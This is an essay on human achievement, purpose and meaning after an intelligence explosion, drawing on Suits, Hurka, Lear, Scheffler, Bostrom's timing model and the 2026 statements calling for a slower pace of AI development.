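In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, which he had calculated by hand, though only the first 527 were right. He also spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers. Lederman notes that by the 1940s a machine could have produced this table in a day. That made Shanks's table much less useful, but it did not change how difficult the work had been for him. Someone who did the same calculations by hand today, with a computer available, would need a different reason for doing so.

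People also may not deserve credit for overcoming obstacles they could remove. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, deny that someone can earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. This seems right for a surgeon who chooses to operate with one hand, but not for a golfer who uses a club when she could drop the ball in the hole by hand. The surgeon's restriction interferes with treating the patient, while the golfer came to play under hers. Ruth can claim the same kind of credit as the golfer if she wanted the challenge as well as the theorem.

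### Suits's utopia of games

Bernard Suits turned such restrictions into a definition of games. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a comic dialogue about the insect in Aesop's fable who played all summer while the ant worked. Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, explains that the definition has three parts:

- **A goal** that people could describe and reach without the game, such as standing on top of a mountain.
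- **Rules** that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as taking a helicopter.
- **An attitude** of accepting the rules willingly, because they make the activity possible.

Suits sums up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would rather have the machine.

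By this definition, Ruth is playing a game if she refuses to ask the machine because she wants the challenge. But if she can understand the problem only by working through it, the obstacle is necessary and she is not playing. Suits's utopia has no necessary obstacles, because people there can snap their fingers to get a beautiful house, an ideal sexual partner or complete scientific understanding of the universe. He thinks they would eventually go back to building houses by hand because carpentry takes skill. Since nobody would have to build a house to have one, carpentry would be a game. Suits argues that utopian life would consist mainly of such games, which are what Bostrom calls artificial purposes.

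Visiting a brother to keep a promise would still not be a game, because there is no easier way to keep it. According to Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia*, the Grasshopper also thinks that art would have no subject in utopia, since art deals with things like frustration, moral dilemmas and sorrow. But serious players are often frustrated, and a carpenter whose roof collapsed after two years' work could write a song about it.

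Hurka doesn't agree with Suits that playing games is the highest good, but he thinks that playing them well is good in itself, for two reasons. A good game is difficult, unlike rock, paper, scissors. Also, someone who plays for the sake of the challenge loves something good for the feature that makes it good. Hurka regards this love as a further good, just as it is good to be pleased by another person's happiness. In his reply to Hurka, Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* objects to both views. Tasioulas's view is more reassuring for people who can't match machines, because someone who plays badly is still playing.

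Hurka also recognises a limit to what games can offer. A ball in a hole does nobody any good, so the value of golf has to come from the process of getting it there. If one of two equally difficult activities also frees a nation from oppression, it is more useful, and Hurka argues that it is also better in itself. He thinks we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. If anyone in utopia could cure a disease by pressing a button, people could still go through all the procedures of medicine, but they would miss the value of curing patients who would otherwise have stayed ill.

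The argument at the start of this section is therefore partly right, since some of an achievement's value depends on the achievement being needed. An intelligence explosion could remove that part of the value while leaving the part that comes from difficulty and skill. Hurka compares this loss to the philosopher G. E. Moore's point that a perfect world could not contain compassion for real pain, though nobody would keep the pain for the sake of the compassion.

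Some professions would also make better games than others. A doctor can't treat real patients the hard way for the challenge when a cure is available, so a game of medicine would need simulated patients. Leaving a theorem unproved usually hurts nobody, so Ruth could carry on with real mathematics.

### Sharing the work with machines

People often work with machines instead of competing with them or working without them. Danaher and Nyholm judge achievements at work by the value of what a person produces, how much the person contributes to it, how much effort and time they put in, and whether they do it voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three of these, and they call the resulting loss an "achievement gap".

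The loss of achievement is clearest when a machine takes over a whole job, but people who keep their jobs can also lose out. An Amazon warehouse worker may collect goods along a route that an algorithm has planned, without using any of his own judgment. People who direct machines usually keep more of the achievement. But the designers of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not work out its winning moves, and some of those moves surprised them.

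Tubali reports in *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier* that Nyholm's favourite example is the DeepMind employee who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Nobody thinks this man became the new champion. He was Aja Huang, a strong amateur player who had helped write the program, but placing its stones took none of that skill. Nyholm fears that more and more people will have jobs like this.

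Hurka's scoring system can show how a gap opens. Suppose a machine proves the four smaller results under Ruth's theorem and she does the rest. The theorem then scores 3 and the two lemmas 1 each, so her total falls from 17 to 5. If the machine instead plans the proof and she proves only the four smaller results, she scores 4.

But the machine would also save her time. Suppose she uses it to prove four theorems in this way, and then combines them to prove a fifth, more important one. Each of the four scores 5, counting its lemmas, and the fifth scores 13 because twelve other goals served as means to it. Her total is 33, almost twice what she would have scored for the original theorem alone.

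So it matters which claim about achievement gaps someone is making. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes the weak claim that automation may create gaps from the strong claim that it may reduce opportunities for achievement on balance. The warehouse worker is evidence for the weak claim. Ruth's larger project would count against the strong claim only while she needed to do part of it herself, and after an intelligence explosion the machine could combine the theorems too.

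Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies, such as letting factory workers add their own carvings to machine-made furniture, or encouraging people to take pride in what their team achieves. They also suggest looking for achievement outside work, though they warn that automation could create gaps there too. Leisure has an advantage over work because the members of a chess club can agree to leave machines out without risking bankruptcy, as a furniture company would.

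### Go and chess after the machines won

The best evidence about how people respond comes from games. Lee Sedol had won 18 world titles when he lost to AlphaGo by four games to one. He thought he had probably won his one game because of a bug in the program. When he announced his retirement in 2019, he explained that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). In 2024, he said that people used to be in awe of creativity, originality and innovation, but that much of that had disappeared since AI arrived (Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sedol*).

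AlphaGo took away Lee's place at the top, which very few Go players have ever held, though it did not make his titles any less difficult to win. His remarks about originality suggest a loss that could affect more people. When the best humans were the best players anywhere, a brilliant new move could add to what was known about Go, but a player can be just as inventive without adding anything if a program can already find a better move.

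Other professionals kept playing. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how professional play changed, using more than 5.8 million moves made between 1950 and 2021. To judge the quality of these moves, Shin and colleagues used a Go program stronger than any human to generate 58 billion alternative patterns of play and compare the chances of winning. If a player's move gave her a 48% chance and the program's move would have given her 52%, her move was four percentage points worse. They conclude that superhuman AI "may have improved" human decisions, and that the improvement was accompanied by more moves that no professional had played before.

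They are right to be cautious, because a comparison of play before and after AlphaGo can't easily rule out other changes in how professionals trained. A move that is new in human games may also have been copied from a program. Copying only takes memory, so novelty could rise in the records while the originality that Lee valued declined. But a player who studies the program's move until she understands why it works has become better at Go, and she will have to use that understanding by herself when her opponent does something unexpected.

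Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but an essay in Nautilus reports that more people play chess now than ever and that participation in face-to-face tournaments has grown. Chess.com has passed 150 million members. Many of them may not play regularly, and the internet might have made chess more popular even without strong programs. But these figures are good evidence against the prediction that people will give up a game once machines are better at it.

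The machines have still changed how chess is played at the top level. Grandmasters now study with them, and Jason Polak, a commenter on Lederman's essay, complains that this has made the world championship more technical and less interesting. He thinks it is also why people practise Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings far less useful.

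Lee's despair is compatible with the popularity of chess. Most members of Chess.com never expected to be the best in the world and were used to losing. Lee had organised his life around being the best, which a machine made impossible.

### How far science is like a game

Mathematicians can't protect their achievements by excluding machines, as chess players can. Two people playing chess start a new game, however many games computers have won. But once a machine has published a proof of Ruth's theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. According to Lederman, the Fields Medalist Terence Tao expects machines to prove thousands of theorems at once. Mathematics has infinitely many theorems, so there will always be more to prove, but far fewer of them will interest people.

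Lederman also cites another Fields medallist, Akshay Venkatesh, who expects people to think differently about mathematics once machines can do the reasoning. Lederman takes him to suggest that mathematics might become less about getting answers and more about human understanding. People would then be better off than if they had only games, because understanding is worth having in a way that getting a ball into a hole is not. Someone who understands why there are infinitely many prime numbers has gained something, even though Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago.

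This would not replace everything that mathematicians value. A student who follows Euclid's proof has not discovered it. Lederman, who was trained to produce knowledge and not just acquire it, himself finds little consolation in learning what machines have already discovered.

The essay in Nautilus offers mechanical watches as another model for science. In 1969 Seiko introduced a quartz watch far more accurate than any mechanical one, and the Swiss watch industry nearly collapsed. It recovered by making ever more elaborate mechanical watches. Some contain a tourbillon, a device from 1795 that compensated for the effect of gravity on pocket watches and now mainly displays the watchmaker's skill. Mechanical watches are a better comparison than chess because they began with a practical use and lost much of it to quartz watches.

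Mechanical watchmaking could become a craft because quartz watches met the practical need to tell the time. Science could become a craft in the same way only if machines took over its practical work. Until then, a malaria researcher who treated her work as a game would be ignoring the main reason for doing it, which is to stop people dying of the disease. Even afterwards, people might still have to do some necessary work, such as checking that the machines' medicines were safe.

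Lederman's deepest worry is about people who only follow the work of others. He doesn't consider himself one of the stars of philosophy or science, but he understands enough of what the stars do to feel that he belongs to a shared project. He fears that the work of superintelligent machines would be as alien to him as his own is to a cockroach. The Nautilus essay is more hopeful. It compares scientists after an intelligence explosion to people visited by a far more knowledgeable species, who might spend generations learning what the visitors know. Such learning could be an achievement on Bradford's account, since it would be difficult and take great competence. But it would be impossible if the machines' ideas were beyond any human mind.

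## Suddenness: what the speed of the change adds

We can isolate the effects of suddenness by comparing two worlds that reach the same end state, a slow one that takes three centuries and a fast one that takes five years. In both, machines eventually do everything useful better than people can, and people are rich and healthy. Anything people lose in both worlds, such as the need for their work or the chance to cure a disease themselves, results from the end state, so only the differences between the worlds are effects of speed.

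### The slow world and the fast world

| During the change | Slow world (300 years) | Fast world (5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| New generations, at 25 years each | 12 | None |
| National elections, at one every four years | 75 | 1 |
| Most of the change that one 40-year career could span | About 13% | All of it |
| Deaths, at today's rate | About 19 billion | About 0.3 billion |

The last row uses the figure of 170,000 deaths a day from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The row overstates the slow world's losses, because medicine there would improve over time. Most of the people who would die in the slow world have not been born yet.

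In the slow world, a profession can end without anyone having to leave it. A surgeon notices that fewer students are applying, and her grandson never considers the job. In the fast world, a man qualifies as a surgeon at 33, after fifteen years of training, and by the time he is 38 nobody needs surgeons. He may end up as happy as anyone in the slow world, but he spent fifteen years preparing for a life he did not get. Children would have a similar problem. A girl who is twelve when the change starts is seventeen when it ends, and her parents have raised her to study hard so that people will need her one day.

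New ways of living also take time to become established. The long-term unemployed Germans who became more satisfied when they retired were moving into a role that everyone around them understood. Bismarck introduced state pensions in 1889, but retirement took generations to become a stage of life that most people expected. In the fast world, people would have to work out what a respectable life without work looked like while already living without it.

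People cope with sudden change all the time. A woman who leaves a farming village for a foreign city may change her work, language and neighbours within a week, but she can learn from the many people who already know how to live there. In a fast intelligence explosion, everyone would be a newcomer at the same time, so there would be no experienced residents to learn from.

Slow change can also be cruel. English handloom weavers spent decades competing with power looms while their pay fell, and some of them might have been better off if their trade had collapsed in a year.

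### A century in a decade

In Forethought's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think the rapid growth of AI research effort would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The first moon landing comes in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

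Rapid change would be difficult because people would go on thinking, learning and talking at their old speed. If human thought sped up as much as everything else, nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of change at the normal pace in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that people would struggle to make decisions fast enough to keep up, but they don't claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

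AI advisers could help with some of this by summarising a treaty in seconds or collecting the opinions of a million people in an afternoon. But some knowledge takes decades to acquire, however clever the adviser. Nobody can find out within five years how children raised largely by machines feel about it at thirty. The fast world would have to decide whether to raise children this way without first trying it in one country and waiting for the results, as the slow world could.

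### Lear on the end of the Crow way of life

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks how people should face the possibility that their culture will collapse. His example is the Crow, a people of the American West whom the US government confined to a reservation in 1884. Their chief, Plenty Coups, said near the end of his life that the hearts of his people fell to the ground when the buffalo went away, and that "after this nothing happened."

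In *A Different Kind of Courage*, his review of the book, the philosopher Charles Taylor (2007) explains why Lear takes these words literally and not just as an expression of sadness. One way for a Crow warrior to win honour, or "count coups", was to plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and defend that spot or die. On the reservation there were no more wars between tribes, so planting a stick could not count even as a failed attempt at a coup. Lear compares two people who can't have a buffalo burger. One is told at a restaurant that the last buffalo is dead, while the other lives in a future without restaurants, where nothing anyone does could count as ordering.

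Most of the achievements that machines threaten are no harder to get than the first diner's burger. A mathematician can still prove a theorem after a machine has proved it, though the result is no longer new. But some acts could become impossible in Lear's stronger sense. Many people think providing for a family is a large part of living well. If machines supplied every family with everything it needed, a father could work all night and nothing he did would count as providing. This would also be true in the slow world, but there the last people who had built their lives around providing would have died long before it became impossible.

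The Point's *on preservation* applies Lear to AI that already exists. It compares counting coups with merit, and argues that if people routinely pass off a machine's work as their own, the idea of deserving credit for work may stop making sense. This seems too strong. Chess players still know exactly what cheating with a computer is because they have kept a clear rule about who must choose the moves. The essay proposes protecting places where people read, write and argue without AI. This would help preserve such distinctions, and it doesn't require slowing AI development.

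Taylor gives one reason why modern people are less vulnerable than the Crow were. If classical concerts vanished, a violinist would be hit hard but could still be a wife, a churchgoer or a campaigner. Among the Crow, war gave meaning to nearly everything else. Children took their names from a famous man's exploits, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds in battle, and prayers were largely about war. A father who could not teach his son to be a warrior hardly knew what being a father meant. An intelligence explosion would affect many modern roles at once, unlike the failure of a single industry, but it would leave roles that depend on a particular person, such as being somebody's friend.

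The comparison is weakest as evidence about speed, because the Crow also lost control of their lives to a more powerful state, which outlawed their wars and ran the reservations badly. Taylor describes the American government's record of breaking agreements with native peoples as shameful. The Crow's despair might have been much the same if the conquest had taken a century. Their earlier history suggests that choice matters a great deal. They made an enormous change themselves after acquiring horses in the eighteenth century, rebuilding their hunting, warfare and ideas of honour around them within a few generations.

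According to Lear, Plenty Coups was told in a boyhood dream that the old life would end and that he should be like the chickadee, which listens and learns from others. He concluded that the Crow would find a new way to live well, although he could not yet say what it would be. Lear calls this "radical hope" because it is hope for a good that the person hoping does not yet have the concepts to understand. Plenty Coups led his people into farming, urged the young to go to university and took delegations to Washington that succeeded in keeping large areas of land.

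People facing an intelligence explosion could hope as Plenty Coups did, which would be more honest than pretending to know what a good life afterwards would be like. But the Crow could observe farmers and lawyers who already lived in the world they were entering, and people facing an explosion would have no such examples. Plenty Coups's courage also does not excuse the government that made it necessary, so a company could not justify imposing a sudden change on people by saying that they are resilient.

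### Scheffler on depending on the future

Speed can also affect people before anything has happened. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to suppose that you will live out your normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In a second version, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile, so the people now alive are the last. His argument runs roughly as follows:

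1. In either case, many people would lose interest in things they now care about, such as looking for a cure for cancer, and perhaps also in writing music or studying history.
2. This would happen even though their own lives were no shorter.
3. So much of what we value depends on our confidence that other people will live after us.

Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and that we stay fairly calm about this. So strangers who haven't been born yet may, oddly, matter more to our projects than our own survival does.

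The first premise is a guess about psychology, and Scheffler's critics have questioned how far it extends. Susan Wolf, replying in the same book, thinks that people might recover from the shock and that caring for one another might give them enough reason to go on. She seems right about comforting a frightened neighbour, which is worth doing even if the world has only a week left. Scheffler's claim is much stronger about building a seed bank or a cathedral.

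Expecting an intelligence explosion is like Scheffler's cases only if one expects it to end humanity. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes about his chances of reaching 65 before an AI apocalypse. Someone who shares his fear faces both Scheffler's problem and the prospect of an early death.

People who expect humanity to survive can still doubt that their own work is needed. A cancer researcher who thinks machines will find the cure in six years still believes that patients will be cured, but she loses confidence in her own part in curing them. This can also change what people do with their lives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for disease, and moved into AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would be the most effective way to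 speed that work up. A nurse with a mortgage could hardly do the same, so his case is weak evidence of how most people would respond. We could learn more from surveys that asked people what they had given up or put off, such as a degree or a child, as well as whether they were worried.

A third possibility is that people survive but no longer care about anything we care about. In her reply to Scheffler, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin asks whether we want our particular values to last or only want people to go on valuing things. Our descendants might be as strange to us after three centuries of gradual change as our children would be after five years of upheaval. But if change were gradual, each generation would pass its songs and causes on to people it had raised, who could decide what to keep. After a sudden change, a composer might see her own audience lose interest within a few years.

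Expecting sudden change can do harm even if the expectation is mistaken. If a student drops out of medical school because she expects machines to replace doctors by 2031, and they don't, she has given up a medical career because of a wrong prediction. A forecast of slow change would have given her no reason to leave.

### When the values of one moment become permanent

Most of the losses so far are temporary, since the surgeon and the composer will not live for ever and their successors will grow up in the new world. A mistake about values could last much longer. The argument is:

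1. After an intelligence explosion, those in power could use machines to make their decisions extremely hard to reverse.
2. If the change is fast, people will make these decisions with the values they happen to have at the time.
3. The values of any one time probably include serious mistakes.
4. So a fast change would probably make serious mistakes permanent.

History supports the third premise. An explosion in 1800 would have come when slavery was legal across most of the Americas and hardly any women could vote. The first premise is plausible because machines that enforced the law without ageing or having second thoughts would remove some of the ways bad arrangements have ended in the past. Rulers died, soldiers refused to fire on crowds, and children came to disagree with their parents. Forethought expects decisions of this kind about who controls superintelligence, what rights digital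 beings have and who owns resources in space.

One objection is that the slow world would have more opportunities to go wrong. If each of its twelve generations had a one-in-ten chance of making some terrible arrangement permanent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 72%. But early generations would not have the machines to make anything permanent, so most of the danger would come near the end in both worlds. By then, people in the slow world would have had generations of practice living with capable machines. Values could also get worse over three centuries. Anyone who expects this has a reason to prefer the fast world, though they would need to be unusually confident in present values.

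Another possible remedy, besides delay, is to make hurried decisions expire. For example, a legislature could grant property rights in space for twenty years and then require a new vote, so that people who had grown up in the new world could have their say. This would work only if nobody became powerful enough in the meantime to cancel the vote.

### What waiting costs

Bostrom argues that delay has a price which those who call for it tend to overlook. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill her, but so will the disease if she waits too long. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and sets aside future generations. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or keep people as healthy as twenty-year-olds, with a life expectancy of about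 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend people's remaining lives only to 60 years, the limit drops to 33%.

These limits show when a gamble raises average life expectancy, but a person can reasonably refuse such a gamble. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he allows for this reluctance, and for research that makes AI safer over time, he finds that the best policy is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. On the forum where he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. Häggström calls the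 case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The model also makes a short delay look deadlier than it would be. People in it die at a constant rate of one in forty a year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is about one in 130. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a year's delay raises life expectancy in the model only if it cuts that risk to below about 7.8%. At the actual death rate, cutting it to 9.4% would be enough. (The gap would narrow for long delays, because the people now alive would be getting older.)

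Bostrom's delays are for making AI safe, but we can also use his numbers to judge which harms of suddenness could justify waiting. Suppose a sudden explosion left everyone disoriented and miserable for ten years. That would be less than 1% of a 1,400-year life, and most people would accept it to avoid dying of cancer, but it would be a sixth of a 60-year life, which is much harder to dismiss. If lives became that long, broken careers and a confused decade would be weak reasons for delay, and the case for a slower pace would depend mainly on lasting harms, such as people losing any say over the rules.

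The people harmed by delay would not be the ones who benefit most from it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the very poor have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence. A seventy-year-old man with heart failure may want it this year, while his eight-year-old granddaughter could wait twenty years and grow up knowing what she was preparing for.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

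In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Most of the concern was about safety, but some signatories wrote about society's ability to adjust. Stephanie Chan of Google feared that AI would progress far faster than societies and states could adapt. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of Inherent, wrote that people need time to understand how they will use advanced AI systems together. OpenAI's Shantanu Jain thought it might be best for humanity "for the future to not arrive all at once" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that society might need time to "harden" around new levels of capability (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI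 companies are calling for a slowdown*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public deliberation would be good. He also knows that delay can do harm, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He does not want development to stop, and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

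Slowing a change down does not by itself give people a say in it. A company could spend thirty years building something most people never agreed to, while people who had fair warning and a vote might approve a change that took only three years. The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that Danny Sawyer of Google signed the statement even though he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

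Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Adding two years to the fast world's five would allow another election and some better laws, and might let a surgeon finish retraining. But the girl who was twelve at the start would be nineteen at the end, and she would still have spent her childhood preparing for the old world.

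## From a hypothetical event to conclusions about value

The arguments about essence, worth, purpose and achievement all claim that if machines come to outdo people at everything, then human effort loses its point, or humans matter less. A conditional claim like this can be true even if the event never happens. But people plan their lives around what they expect, and they can easily start treating a possibility as a certainty.

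### How the "if" drops out

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised this habit in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. An "if-and-then" statement begins by suggesting a possible technology and ends with a consequence that needs attention now, as if the possibility were already a fact. In one of his examples, Nordmann accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects when people shorten this to the accusation that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

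Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that machines will take over all useful work in her lifetime, and a 50% chance that she would find life empty if they did. She should put the chance of ending up with an empty life for this reason at 5%. If she forgets that the 50% applies only if machines take over, she will treat that chance as 50%, and she may give up things she would otherwise have wanted.

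A forecast based on a trend can also rest on an unstated "if". Nordmann describes a device that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. In 2002 they could transmit 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could transmit 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, a similar rate of progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" is ambiguous. If the speed rose by the same number of bits every year, patients would reach about 22 letters a minute in 2020, far slower than speech. If it grew twentyfold every four years, they would reach about 179,000.

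Nordmann also objects to a remark Bostrom made in 2006, that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could be false. He thinks Bostrom was shifting the burden of proof, as creationists do when they demand absolute proof of evolution. The charge is unfair, because Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility. Nordmann also called human-level AI "incredible", which is harder to defend now. By his own test, an extrapolation is reasonable if it underlies research that somebody is already funding, and several companies now name superintelligence as their aim.

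He would still want people to examine the promise itself rather than the future it describes. If a company says its machines will free everyone from drudgery, for example, people can ask which jobs it considers drudgery and whether the people who do them agree.

### Whether speculation wastes attention

Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on remote possibilities. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones give a possible example of such waste. In 1986 Eric Drexler described tiny self-replicating machines that could turn the world into "grey goo". The idea dominated public perceptions of nanotechnology, and Drexler later complained that the fear was interfering with research. King and colleagues think it probably took up attention that ethicists could have given to duller questions, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic.

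The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that whether a problem is speculative is beside the point. She thinks ethicists should concentrate on whatever most promotes what is valuable, even if it isn't the most immediate or likely problem. An improbable event can deserve attention if its consequences would be terrible enough. She also argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

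The history of genetics gives her some support. In 1999 the geneticist Francis Collins imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 taking several genetic tests and getting drugs matched to the results. King and colleagues point out that medicine had not reached that stage by 2010. But the Human Genome Project had set aside 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and insurers might use genetic information. King and colleagues say this work helped people write suitable guidelines and laws, even though the forecast dates were wrong. The project also brought new money into ethics, so the amount of attention available for ethics was not fixed.

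Roache's principle needs a limit, because almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, discusses "mere possibility arguments", which recommend or reject something just because of what it might lead to. Some of these arguments are good. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a new pistol and puts it to his head for fun, someone should stop him, because it may be loaded. A less convincing example is the 1969 scare that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would replace all the normal water on Earth and end life. Scientists soon showed that polywater didn't exist.

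Hansson recommends looking for possibilities that support the opposite conclusion before acting on any one possibility. Someone who opposes superintelligence because it might leave people without a purpose should consider that it might also give them purposes nobody has thought of. Neither possibility should decide the matter until someone gives a reason to think it is more likely than the other, but considering them takes little effort.

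### Extreme cases as tests of what people value

Nordmann himself welcomes far-fetched scenarios when nobody mistakes them for forecasts. For example, a woman who asks whether she would keep her own body and mind if she could choose any may learn something about herself, even though she will never have the choice.

*The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (Johnson and Romanis, 2023) defends this use of speculation with a case from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to gain money from the death. Jones plans to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls unconscious into the water, and Jones lets him drown. The motives and results are the same, so if Jones seems just as bad as Smith, the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. The case is useful even if nobody believes that Smith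 and Jones exist.

Imagining an intelligence explosion can be useful in the same way. If we imagine that people keep their health, wealth and friends but nobody needs their work, we can ask what being needed adds to a life. The scenario can also expose a bad theory, such as the view that people matter only because they are useful. After an explosion nobody would be useful, so the theory implies that nobody would matter. Anyone who finds this absurd should also reject the theory's implication that a man who is too ill to work today doesn't matter.

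Johnson and Romanis similarly argue that imaginary technologies can make present problems easier to see. One writer they discuss imagines artificial wombs arriving in today's unequal health systems, where white women could choose whether to use them and black women would face coercion. They add that scholars should be clear about what they hope to learn from such a scenario and should not assume that the technology is inevitable.

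Hansson is more cautious, because our moral intuitions developed for ordinary life and may be unreliable in bizarre cases. He also thinks a moral theory should state what it covers. A case about uploaded minds can't refute a theory that covers only beings like us, just as a study of how butterflies fly can't refute a theory about birds. These arguments give us good reason to distrust our reactions to the strangest examples. Someone who feels that a perfect robot father would be creepy may be reacting to the clumsy robots he has seen. The arguments are weaker when the people in the scenario are like us and only their circumstances have changed.

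A thought experiment also can't show that people would be miserable if machines did everything, because that is a prediction, and people are often wrong about how they would feel. It can still show that difficulty and usefulness are separate reasons to admire an achievement. Armin Grunwald, who has written on the ethics of nanotechnology, thinks speculation about future technology belongs to "explorative philosophy" and can never count as applied ethics. That is too strict if such speculation changes how we ought to treat the man who is too ill to work.

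### What nobody can know in advance

Vinge thought the singularity would be a point beyond which our models of the world no longer apply. If nothing about the world after that point is knowable, nobody can know whether life in it will have purpose. But Vinge also predicted that the human era would end, and other writers have described life afterwards in detail, including its weightlifting contests.

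Vinge's claim is more plausible if it is only about what the machines will think and do. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. She can still predict that she will lose, but only because she knows that the program's goal is to checkmate her. If she didn't know its goal, she couldn't predict even the result, and people might not know the goals of a superintelligence.

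Some things would be true whatever the machines did. Nobody could change who their grandparents were, or keep a promise to visit a brother by sending a robot. Bostrom also stipulates his solved world rather than predicting it. Vinge's claim is a good reply to someone who *expects* a solved world, but we can still ask what people in one could live for.

### Judging a life before living it

Even with a complete description of the future, people might not know how good it would be to live in it. In 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences transform a person. They teach her something she couldn't have learned otherwise, just as nobody can learn the taste of durian from a description, and they can also change what she cares about.

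Paul's best-known example is becoming a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say it is wonderful, but that you can't understand it until you try it. To choose rationally, you would usually multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and compare the totals for each option, but here you don't know what value to give life as a vampire. You might also love it because you had gained preferences that now disgust you, and it isn't clear which preferences should count. Paul suggests that you can still choose according to whether you want to discover what such a life is like.

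Her argument applies less to an intelligence explosion if machines change and people don't. Most of us have already cooked a meal when we could have bought a better one. The difficulty becomes serious if people alter their own minds, perhaps to enjoy art far beyond Shakespeare. Nordmann goes further, saying we can't really imagine ourselves as anything other than what we are. He can wish he played the piano like Glenn Gould, but he sees no standpoint from which to say that humanity as a whole would be better. He wonders whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start beating one another up.

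People can still make some judgments about a way of life from outside it. A six-year-old may pity adults because they talk all evening and never play with dolls. She is right that they have given up dolls, but she can't yet see what is so good about conversation. We may be in her position when we think about people with altered minds. We can often tell what their lives would lack, but we are poor judges of what would replace it, so we should be less confident that their lives would be empty.

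The approval of people who had already changed wouldn't settle the question either. If a drug made everyone who took it glad to have taken it, their gladness would be poor evidence that it was good for them.

### The comparison with religious hope

Many enthusiasts are confident that superintelligence will be wonderful. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* examines the claims that it will fix the climate and bring massive prosperity. Some people propose building AI faster, despite the energy it uses, hoping that a superintelligence will solve the climate crisis. This is an example of if-and-then reasoning, since people would accept more warming now in exchange for a solution that may never come.

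According to the paper, supporters face a dilemma. A machine with the greatest possible intelligence in every respect might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might take too long to find the answer. A more limited machine is more likely, but it might lack the ability the problem requires. Solving climate change also requires cooperation, because a great many people would have to stop acting in their own short-term interest.

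The paper's argument for doubting AI's abilities relies partly on the failings of outdated systems. Its point about cooperation holds up better but is not decisive, because people would need to agree on much less if a machine discovered extremely cheap clean energy.

The paper also endorses the computer scientist Ernest Davis's observation that some discussions of superintelligence have a messianic quality, because they treat great intelligence as virtual omnipotence. In 2012 the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the hope of living on as software with religious faith. In both, people expect that a being of enormous power will come, that it will save or destroy us, and that those it saves may live for ever.

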